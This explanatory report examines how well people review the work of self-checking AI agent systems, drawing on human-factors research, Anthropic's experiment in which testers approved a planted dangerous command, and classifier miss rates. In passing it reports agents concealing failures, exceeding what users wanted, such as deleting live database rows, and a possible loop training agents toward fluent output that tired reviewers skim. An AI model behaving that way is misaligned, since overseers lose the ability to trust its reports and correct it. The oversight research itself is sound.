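# Measuring the Quality of Human Review in AI Agent Systems That Check Their Own Work

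## How people came to approve only the final output

In systems built from AI agents, human review means that a person examines what the software has produced and can approve it, change it or send it back. As recently as February 2026, this mostly happened in small steps. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, required the user to approve each action before it ran, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By the end of that year, in much software work, a person set a task, a group of agents planned, carried out and checked the work, and the person then saw the result. Approval at that point may be a real test of the work or a formality, and the records don't show which.

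### Agents, and how they divide the work

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes text in and returns text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, for example by editing a file or querying a database, and observes what happened, then repeats the steps. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. It can also pause the loop until a person approves the next action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats autonomy as a setting of the harness that can be adjusted by task, tool and company policy. The amount of human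 review can therefore change overnight without any change to the model, as it did for many Claude Code users in August 2026.

Larger jobs go to several agents with separate roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, set thousands of agents to work building a web browser. An early version of the system had four roles. A planner laid out the approach and the deliverables. An executor took charge of the plan and handed tasks to workers, which wrote the code. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round.

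Lin dropped the judge once the agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well. A later version added an "integrator", an agent for central quality control, but Lin removed it because hundreds of workers queued up behind it. Requiring every saved change to be fully correct also slowed the system badly, so Lin accepted a small, steady error rate and suggested a repair pass before release. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour. Tolerating errors was sensible in a research project that nobody meant to ship. But the same pressure seems to apply to products of all kinds, because checking every step slows the work even when the checker is an agent, and so checking drifts towards the end.

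Some of the checks in such a pipeline are ordinary programs, such as automated tests, and others are judgements by another agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this until all the agent reviewers approve. Outside programming, Quartz (2026) reported in July on Claude Science, a research product in which a lead agent splits up a project and a separate reviewer agent audits citations and calculations before publication. A *self-supervising agent system* is a group of agents in which agents, rather than people, check most of the intermediate work. Such systems are still concentrated in software. Reid and colleagues concluded from their consultations with industry that in mid-2026 few organisations outside coding were deliberately building systems of connected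 agents.

### Where people can step in

A *touchpoint* is any point at which a person can approve, change, reject or stop the agents' work. Five of them recur.

| Touchpoint | What the person examines | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The goal, the limits, the agents' permissions | Work on the wrong problem |
| Approving a plan | The proposed approach, before work starts | A bad approach |
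| Approving single actions | One command or edit at a time | That action |
| Approving the finished product | The result, often with test results attached | Its release |
| Auditing afterwards | Logs, samples, incidents | A repetition of the fault |

Zhou and colleagues describe a variant called *escalation*, in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, halts it and brings in a person. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, also lists real-time monitoring, in which the developer watches the agent and can stop it mid-run.

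Review at one stage of an agent's work cannot replace review at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. And if an agent does something irreversible before asking for approval, the user is only being notified and has no control over the action.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for software teams, keeps people at several of these points. A product owner accepts a statement of intent and later a specification, and an engineer accepts the plan. The agent can then apply its changes without asking. Layers of agents review the code, and people review only the regulated and critical parts. Anthropic describes the change as a move from watching the agent's actions to reviewing what it has made after a long session alone. In *final-output review*, the furthest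 extent of this change, a person approves or rejects the finished product without reviewing the steps that led to it.

### Why review moved, and three cases from 2026

Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that experienced engineers used to read a junior colleague's code faster than the junior wrote it, so reviewing kept up with writing although nobody had planned for that. Agents now produce code far faster than a person can read it.

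Approving actions one at a time caused problems for a related reason. Under the old default of Claude Code, users had to approve every file change and command, so, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, they couldn't start a large task and walk away. In its February study, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, against 67% on complex ones. It suggested that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex tasks, give agents more independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls approval of each action impossible for long chains of actions and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action.

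Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would by default send each action to a classifier, a program that either allows or blocks the action. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The payments company Stripe publishes the clearest account of a pipeline in which people take part at the start and the end. The first part of Stripe's *Minions* describes how an engineer starts a run by tagging the agent in a chat message. The agent then works on an isolated machine, cut off from live systems, with no human interaction until it has prepared a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues can examine before it goes in. Automated checks run along the way, including at most two rounds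 of the company's main test suite. The engineer then looks at the result and, if it seems good, asks a second engineer to review it. Engineers can watch a run on a web page, but the second part of *Minions* explains that they cannot interrupt it.

That second part reports more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all reviewed by people and none containing human-written code. InfoQ (2026) repeated the figure in March. The code base handles over $1 trillion in payments a year. Stripe reports how many changes its reviewers approved, but not how many they rejected or how long they spent on each.

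At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight to improve the scores engineers use to judge the driving software. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an agent studies cases the software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and keeps iterating on the results. One run lasted from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and is based on an interview with Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro. Zhou still approves individual steps when the tool reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. He switches back to interactive mode and checks each review before it goes out.

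Lopopolo reported in February that a team at OpenAI, which grew from three engineers to seven, had built an internal product in five months through roughly 1,500 pull requests, with no code written by hand. People can review pull requests but do not have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes.

These three accounts come from technology firms describing their own successes or a customer's, so they show that the arrangement exists but give little evidence of how common it is. A survey by the publisher LeadDev gives some idea. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, November 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Review capacity was the biggest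 delivery bottleneck for 45%, and only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so some caution is warranted, particularly about the bottleneck figure.

There is a decent case for reviewing at the end. Reid and colleagues found companies using agents this way when a person can review the output or a program can verify it, and when the outcome matters more than the process. Stripe also runs its agents on isolated machines, where most mistakes do no harm before review. But the case holds only if the final review can stop a bad change.

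### What a record of approvals leaves open

The easiest number to get from a review system is the *approval rate*, the share of reviewed items that the reviewer approves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. A rate that high could come from people carefully reviewing mostly harmless commands, or from people approving requests without reading them.

Two other measures distinguish these possibilities. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects or corrects under real working conditions. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose five of 100 items are faulty. One reviewer rejects exactly those five, while another rejects five sound items and approves all the faulty ones. Both have an approval rate of 95%, but the first has a catch rate of 100%, while the second has a catch rate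 of zero and a false-alarm rate of about 5% (5 of 95). An approval log alone isn't enough to calculate either rate, because someone has to know which items were faulty, and the faults a reviewer missed are the least likely to be recorded.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving an item without an examination that could have led to rejection, whether or not the item is sound. A reviewer who examines a change properly and approves it has not rubber-stamped it, even if the change has a fault that the material did not reveal.

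Broader statistics on oversight have the same gap. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but that figure counts points of human involvement, which only give someone an opportunity to object. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks evaluators to check for more than an approval button by measuring detection, the quality of interventions, how long they take and how well people recover from errors. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for banks with a similar requirement. A company cannot claim that people approve an agent's material actions just because the software is set up to ask them. The log has to show that reviewers take time, and that they sometimes edit and sometimes reject what the agent proposes. They also suggest adding harmless but incorrect proposals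 to the queue to see how many of them the reviewers catch.

### An example: 400 items a day

A hypothetical company illustrates the shortage of time. Its agents finish 400 items a day, and a person must approve each one before release. Of these items, 360 are routine and reversible, 36 have moderate consequences, and 4 are irreversible, such as a payment the company cannot recall. Two per cent of the items are faulty, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

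The company has two reviewers, each with six hours a day for the task. Together they have

$$2 \times 6 \times 60 = 720 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \frac{720}{400} = 1.8 \text{ minutes per item}.$$

The reviewer has 108 seconds per item to open it, recall what the agents were supposed to do, examine the result, decide, and record the decision. Keeping this pace leaves no time for pauses or talking to a colleague, and requires the reviewer to stay attentive through the sixth hour.

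For some work, 108 seconds is enough. Lopopolo writes that people can review most of his team's small, automated clean-up changes in under a minute. But if a proper examination took ten minutes, the two reviewers would get through 72 items a day and leave 328 unreviewed. Giving all 400 items ten minutes each would take 4,000 minutes, so the company would need twelve reviewers working six hours each. The 108 seconds is an average, and the two reviewers may divide their 720 minutes unevenly.

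## Why reviewers stop checking

Even a reviewer with ten minutes for each item can approve most items after a glance. Psychologists have studied why since about 1950, mostly in pilots, plant operators, airport screeners and radiologists. They have found several separate causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The oldest finding concerns *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for a rare event. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them, partly because the operators are left to monitor it. Drawing on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (quoted in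 the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020).

A developer who watches an agent's run live is in the position of a subject in a vigilance experiment. Reviewing the final output is a little different. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly and vanish, whereas an image in a screening task stays until the expert moves on. A finished pull request also stays available to its reviewer. But people miss things that stay in view too, and they miss more when targets are rare.

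People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the *rare-target effect* or low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

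The usual explanation is that people who have looked at images of many bags and found nothing learn to decide a bag is clear after inspecting less of the image. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, which makes people faster but also makes them miss more. Eye-tracking in radiology fits this explanation, because in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

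Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. The cancers were the same in both settings, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

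In the hypothetical company, 8 of 400 items a day are faulty, or one in 50. That is within the range where the effect appears in the laboratory, and agents that check their own work well will push the rate lower. Some caution is needed because nearly all of this research concerns pictures, and a person who reads code or a financial report has no single shape to look for. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which drivers noticed road hazards less often once the hazards became rare. The explanation, that people stop searching early when they seldom find anything, also doesn't depend on the material.

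### Complacency and automation bias

So far the reviewer could be checking anyone's work. Two further causes appear when a machine does part of the checking.

*Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

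This result suggests that people stop looking once the machine's behaviour becomes predictable. It doesn't prove that a better machine makes people more complacent, because the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. People also seem to stop looking mainly when they have other things to do. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. An engineer who reviews agents' changes between meetings and her own projects is more like the participants who also had to steer.

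*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a reviewer sees that the agents' tests all pass and overlooks a fault that the tests don't cover. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine despite contrary evidence, for example by accepting an agent's summary of a fix when the code in front of them shows no such fix.

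Skitka describes the best-known experiment on both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. She worked on it with Mosier and Burdick, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

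| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed about 3% of the six critical events, and students with it missed about 41%. On average, students with the aid followed nearly two thirds of its wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

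Yet the aid improved the total score. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would correctly conclude that the person and machine together did better on average. It would miss that the person had become poor at catching the machine's failures, the only events for which it needs a reviewer.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they estimated about 81 or 82%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they treated it as a colleague whose job was to watch. Reviewers could easily see a group of checking agents the same way.

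### Reviewers who overrule the machine

People don't always favour the machine. The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit risks to fundamental rights, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

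One group of 460 participants received no advice. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the model's grade. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

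Participants followed the two models' advice at the same low rate. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. In the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI, while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were as likely to follow it whether or not it was designed to be fair. Both are accurate, because a small influence in one direction, repeated over thousands of choices, changes the total even if each person often disagrees with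 the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Hsu and colleagues want banks' logs to show that reviewers reject some of what they see, but those rejections may likewise have little to do with errors. The study is a limited guide to agents because the researchers ran it in 2023 with a simple prediction model and payments of a few euros, and participants picked between two people instead of inspecting a piece of work.

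### Pressure to agree

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals talked about their own work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put the company's interests first. An overseer like this may notice a problem and approve anyway.

Most of the pressure is probably less direct and comes from limits on reviewers' time. Patent offices offer a natural test, because examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Nobody tells the examiners to be lenient, but a refusal takes more work to support than a grant, at least where the refusal needs reasons. The same is true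 of sending back an agent's pull request.

Naito writes the limit on reviewers' time as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the time that a proper review of one item takes and $C$ the reviewers' total time. Past that limit the catch rate, $d$, falls. If $p$ is the share of faulty items, then

$$\text{faults caught} = Vpd, \qquad \text{faults missed} = Vp(1-d).$$

Suppose the hypothetical company's reviewers catch 4 of the 8 faulty items a day and miss the other 4. The agents then double their output, so there are 16 faulty items a day, but the company hires no more reviewers and the catch rate falls from 50% to 25%. The reviewers still catch 4 faulty items a day, but they now miss 12. The number of rejections in the log stays the same, so a manager who watches it would see no sign of the problem.

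Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year. He has not calibrated the model, and he built it for places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit. A company that runs its own agents, however, could cap their output at what its reviewers can examine, so overloaded review there is partly a choice.

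### Loss of skill

A reviewer also has to know the work well enough to recognise a fault. Bainbridge argued that an operator's knowledge develops mainly through use and feedback, and automation reduces both. Operators also needed recent knowledge of the process as well as general skill, so some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what it was doing. A reviewer who first sees the work after the agents have finished it has had no similar chance to become familiar with it.

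The evidence on skill loss from AI is more recent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots which found that flight-deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. It also cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI. The colonoscopy study covered several hospitals, but it was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes could account for part of any decline.

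Neither study is about reviewing. A pilot whose autopilot flies the plane stops practising flying, but an engineer who reviews agents' code all day gets plenty of practice at reviewing, even though she stops practising writing code. Whether that practice maintains her reviewing skill probably depends on feedback. A reviewer who never hears which of her approvals turned out badly has little to learn from, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they lacked this feedback.

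### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine most of these causes into one argument about agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no experiment of its own. They argue that people have to oversee agents while they run, because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions and reviewing outputs alone won't reliably catch the errors. This oversight takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the subject. But agents produce more text than a person can follow, present it in a form that suits the system rather than the reader, and repeatedly interrupt the user for approval. As a result, the paper argues, users stop reading closely and over time lose the skills they need to do so.

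Training an AI agent on users' approvals can create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve anything fluent will train the agent to be fluent. The next version then produces confident summaries that are easy to skim, and its users check even less.

How much of this rests on studies of agents varies from step to step.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence cited | Systems concerned |
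|---|---|---|
| Agents are hard to follow and sometimes conceal failures | Technical studies of agents | Agents |
| Overseers take shortcuts | A study of developers who use agents; a workshop paper on engineers with coding assistants | Agents |
| Repeated approvals tire people | Anthropic's account of its own product; an anonymous online guide; an experiment on boredom | Agents; unmanned vehicles |
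| Long use erodes skill and attention | The colonoscopy study; a 1995 experiment on automation; a study of essay writers | Medical AI, older automation, chatbots |
| Approvals by tired users make agents worse | Studies of flattery and of users' loss of independence | Chatbots |

The evidence on agents best supports the claim that overseers already take shortcuts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for instance, assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. But taking shortcuts can be a sensible use of limited time by someone whose judgement is intact. The paper's central claim, that overseeing agents damages that judgement, rests mostly on analogy.

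The analogy is reasonable, since people lose practice in much the same way whichever machine takes over their work, but it gives little indication of how quickly the damage occurs or how large it is. A good test would follow the same overseers for months and measure what they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on cognitive degradation across different deployments. The feedback loop is even more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and the studies behind it show only that chatbot users like and trust agreeable answers.

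Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but their evidence of lasting harm consists of personal accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is only distantly related to missing a fault in an agent's work. Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that training on human preferences depends on the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

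The older research the paper relies on raises a harder problem. If people cannot watch a quiet process for more than about half an hour, overseeing an agent throughout a long run is the task they are worst at. Some of the paper's own remedies would instead have reviewers make fewer, better-prepared decisions. One is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the related changes together, which is close to final-output review on a smaller scale.

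### What training and explanations can change

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate the problem. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions cannot prevent it.

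A second experiment in Skitka's report had slightly more encouraging results. She had 144 students fly the simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the lesson about the errors reduced errors of commission. Students who had it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told that they could verify. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31. Nothing reduced errors of omission, probably because a trained person can doubt a wrong instruction but has nothing to react to when a warning is missing.

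The common office remedies of ordering people to check everything and reminding them on screen had no measurable effect. Adding a second person didn't help either. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone, perhaps because each relied on the others. The value of Stripe's practice of asking a second engineer to review a change therefore depends on how independent that engineer is from the first.

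Naito notes that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people rarely study explanations in detail and that a fluent one can increase trust in a wrong answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see how much gender and nationality had counted in the generic model's grades, yet they followed that model as often as the fair one. An explanation can help a reviewer who is already examining the work, but it can't make her start examining it, and it gives her more to read.

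Making people think before they see the answer looks more promising. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on *cognitive forcing functions*, which are interface steps that make the user engage with a problem, such as recording a decision before the AI's recommendation appears. These steps can reduce overreliance, although users may like such systems less. A reviewer can't write an agent's whole change herself first, but before opening it she could write down what it should do and what would make her reject it.

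Getting reviewers to catch rare faults is a separate difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies in the laboratory, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. The only remedy that raised the detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for some targets than for others helped people find rare ones, though how often a target appeared still mattered more than the reward.

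Training may do little to reduce misses, because many are close to random. *Errors in visual search* found that people may miss a clearly visible target on one look and find it on another, and that little except more time and attention is likely to help. Vigilance and complacency also seem to respond more to how an organisation arranges the work than to training. Breaks and shorter shifts address the half-hour limit, and a reviewer with no competing task has less reason to become complacent.

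Training is the obvious remedy when reviewers stop checking because they have lost skill, provided that the training consists of doing the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly perform the underlying task without AI. They also recommend that companies drop targets for output volume and not give the approval decision to anyone who benefits from an approval. A course on automation bias would do little for a patent examiner whose hours for each application have just been cut.

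## Evidence that approvals of AI work become automatic

Research on pilots, screeners and radiologists gives good reason to expect that people who approve agents' work will stop examining it, but doesn't show that they do. Two studies from 2026 looked at such people directly. One was an Anthropic experiment on people who approve an agent's commands one at a time, and the other followed people who review agents' code on GitHub.

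### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic reported its experiment in August 2026, in the announcement that made automatic checking the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose, where the agent asked for their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

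Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. The classifier that Claude Code now uses by default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fifty prompts is not an extreme number, since developers who approve actions by hand make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic.

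A fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but it doesn't prove that individual testers became less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap. Even random timing would not fully remove this difference between the groups, because only some testers would reach a fiftieth prompt.

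The more serious limit is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to complete an exercise, so the 13.6% catch rate is probably too low an estimate for real work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have raised the rate. Nobody knows how large the error is. To catch 80% of such commands, developers on real projects would need a catch rate about six times that of the testers.

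Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The vendor's part in recording the answers helps a little, and the design is simple enough for others to repeat. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads.

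A clearly dangerous command is also an easy test for the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the experiment compares how many dangerous commands people and the classifier catch, but not how many safe ones they block.

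Anthropic said in that post that the classifier was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible for a reviewer who looks at a few such changes with full attention, but it would help much less if the reviewer had already answered fifty other prompts that afternoon when the dangerous change appeared.

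Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or in the tasks they gave their agents. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate of harm in ordinary use.

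### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests for single actions and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but several other differences between plans and single actions would produce the same gap.

There are many more reasons to find a plan unsatisfactory than to find a command dangerous. A user may reject a plan to get a different library, a smaller change or another order of work. Many of those rejections are probably closer to editing than to catching an error. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little and may prevent a wasted run, because the work has not started, while rejecting a command interrupts work that the user has already asked for.

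The user also needs different knowledge for the two decisions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows best whether that is what she wanted. To judge a command, she has to know what it will do to her files or to a remote system, and perhaps what the agent did ten steps earlier. She also sees far more commands than plans, and if nearly all the commands are harmless, she soon has little reason to check the next one carefully.

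The 97% approval figure also leaves out many of the least attentive decisions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permitted almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users who turn prompts off produce no approvals to count, so those most tired of prompts may be missing from the figure. But the rules also remove prompts for routine commands, which should make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Nobody has published an estimate of how these effects balance.

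The 39% does show that users don't simply approve everything on the screen. They answer differently when asked about something they have an opinion on. A finished product is like a plan in that the reviewer sees it only once and knows whether it looks like what she asked for, so she may well reject a web page with the wrong layout. But a flaw in how the page stores passwords is more like a dangerous command, and rejecting a bad layout isn't evidence that she would notice it.

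### How different reviewers produce the same approval rate

A 97% approval rate is not by itself evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of proposals if the other 3% were bad.

With $p$ and $d$ again standing for the share of faulty items and the catch rate, and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of items that the reviewer rejects is

$$r = pd + (1-p)f.$$

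An approval log gives only $r$, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each reject 30 of 1,000 items.

| Reviewer | Faulty items | Faulty items rejected | Sound items rejected | Faulty items approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches about as many as Anthropic's testers | 30 | 4 | 26 | 26 | 13% |
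| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 | 3% |
| Rejects only the most obvious faults | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 | 15% |

Knowing the fault rate $p$ puts only an upper limit on the catch rate. The reviewer cannot have caught more faulty items than she rejected, so her catch rate is at most $r/p$, where $r$ is her rejection rate. If 20% of the items are faulty and she rejects 3%, she catches at most 15% of the faults. But if 3% are faulty and she rejects 3%, her catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%, as the first three rows show, because the items she rejected may not be the faulty ones.

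The missing fact is how many of the approved items were faulty. With that number, and the number of faulty items among the rejections, the catch rate follows directly. Suppose a specialist checks the 30 rejected items and finds that 28 were faulty. He then examines a random 100 of the 970 approved items and finds 3 faulty ones. That suggests about 29 faulty items among all the approvals, and so

$$d \approx \frac{28}{28+29} \approx 49\%.$$

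Judged by her rejections, the reviewer looked excellent because nearly all of them were justified, but she missed about half the faults. A sample of 100 is small, so the true number of missed faults could be much lower or higher than 29. Even so, a rough estimate of this kind provides information that another million logged approvals would not.

Anthropic's experiment avoids the problem by planting a fault whose position the experimenters know, much as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks. Its result also helps explain the 3% of prompts that real users reject. If users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and rejected nothing else, about 22% of all prompts ($0.03/0.136$) would have to be dangerous, which is implausible for everyday coding. Either real users catch dangerous commands much more often than the testers did, or most of the commands they reject are harmless but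 unwanted. The second seems more likely to be the main reason, since people often change their minds about what they want an agent to do.

After 50 prompts, the testers blocked about 5% of the dangerous commands, and some of those blocks may have been chance. A person who rejected 3% of all prompts at random would block about 3% of the dangerous commands without reading any of them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the 5% came from recognising danger.

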